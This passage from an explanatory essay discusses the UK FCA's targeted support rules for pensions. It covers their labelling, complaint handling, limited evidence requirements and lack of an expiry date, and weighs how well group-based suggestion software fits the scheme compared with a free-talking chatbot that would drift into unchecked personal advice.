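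The scheme limits the tasks and groups it covers, but customers don't have to show that they lack an adviser. It could therefore displace some personal advice, though someone with complicated finances would still have reason to pay for it. According to JD Supra's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions*, firms must label the service as targeted support, and their duty to monitor it is lighter because each suggestion is a one-off. The FCA and Britain's financial ombudsman, which settles customers' complaints without a lawsuit, have agreed on how to handle complaints. That gives customers some of what Amir and colleagues want for users of legal AI.

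The approach is weaker on evidence and expiry. A firm needs reasonable grounds but does not have to run a trial, and targeted support is a new category of regulated activity with no end date. At least 18 million people may use it within ten years, according to an estimate in *FCA's targeted support rules effective from April 2026* (Baxter, 2025). Good results will also be hard to recognise, because almost any suggestion to invest looks wise while markets rise. The FCA would need to compare customers who received a suggestion with similar people who did not.

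The scheme would suit software that sorts people into groups and gives each group a suggestion that experts have already checked. A small team could test a few dozen suggestions thoroughly instead of reading millions of conversations. A mistake would still reach everyone in a group, but the firm would know who had received it. A chatbot that talks freely would be harder to fit into the scheme, because once it weighs one customer's mortgage against her children's school fees, it is giving personal advice that nobody has checked.
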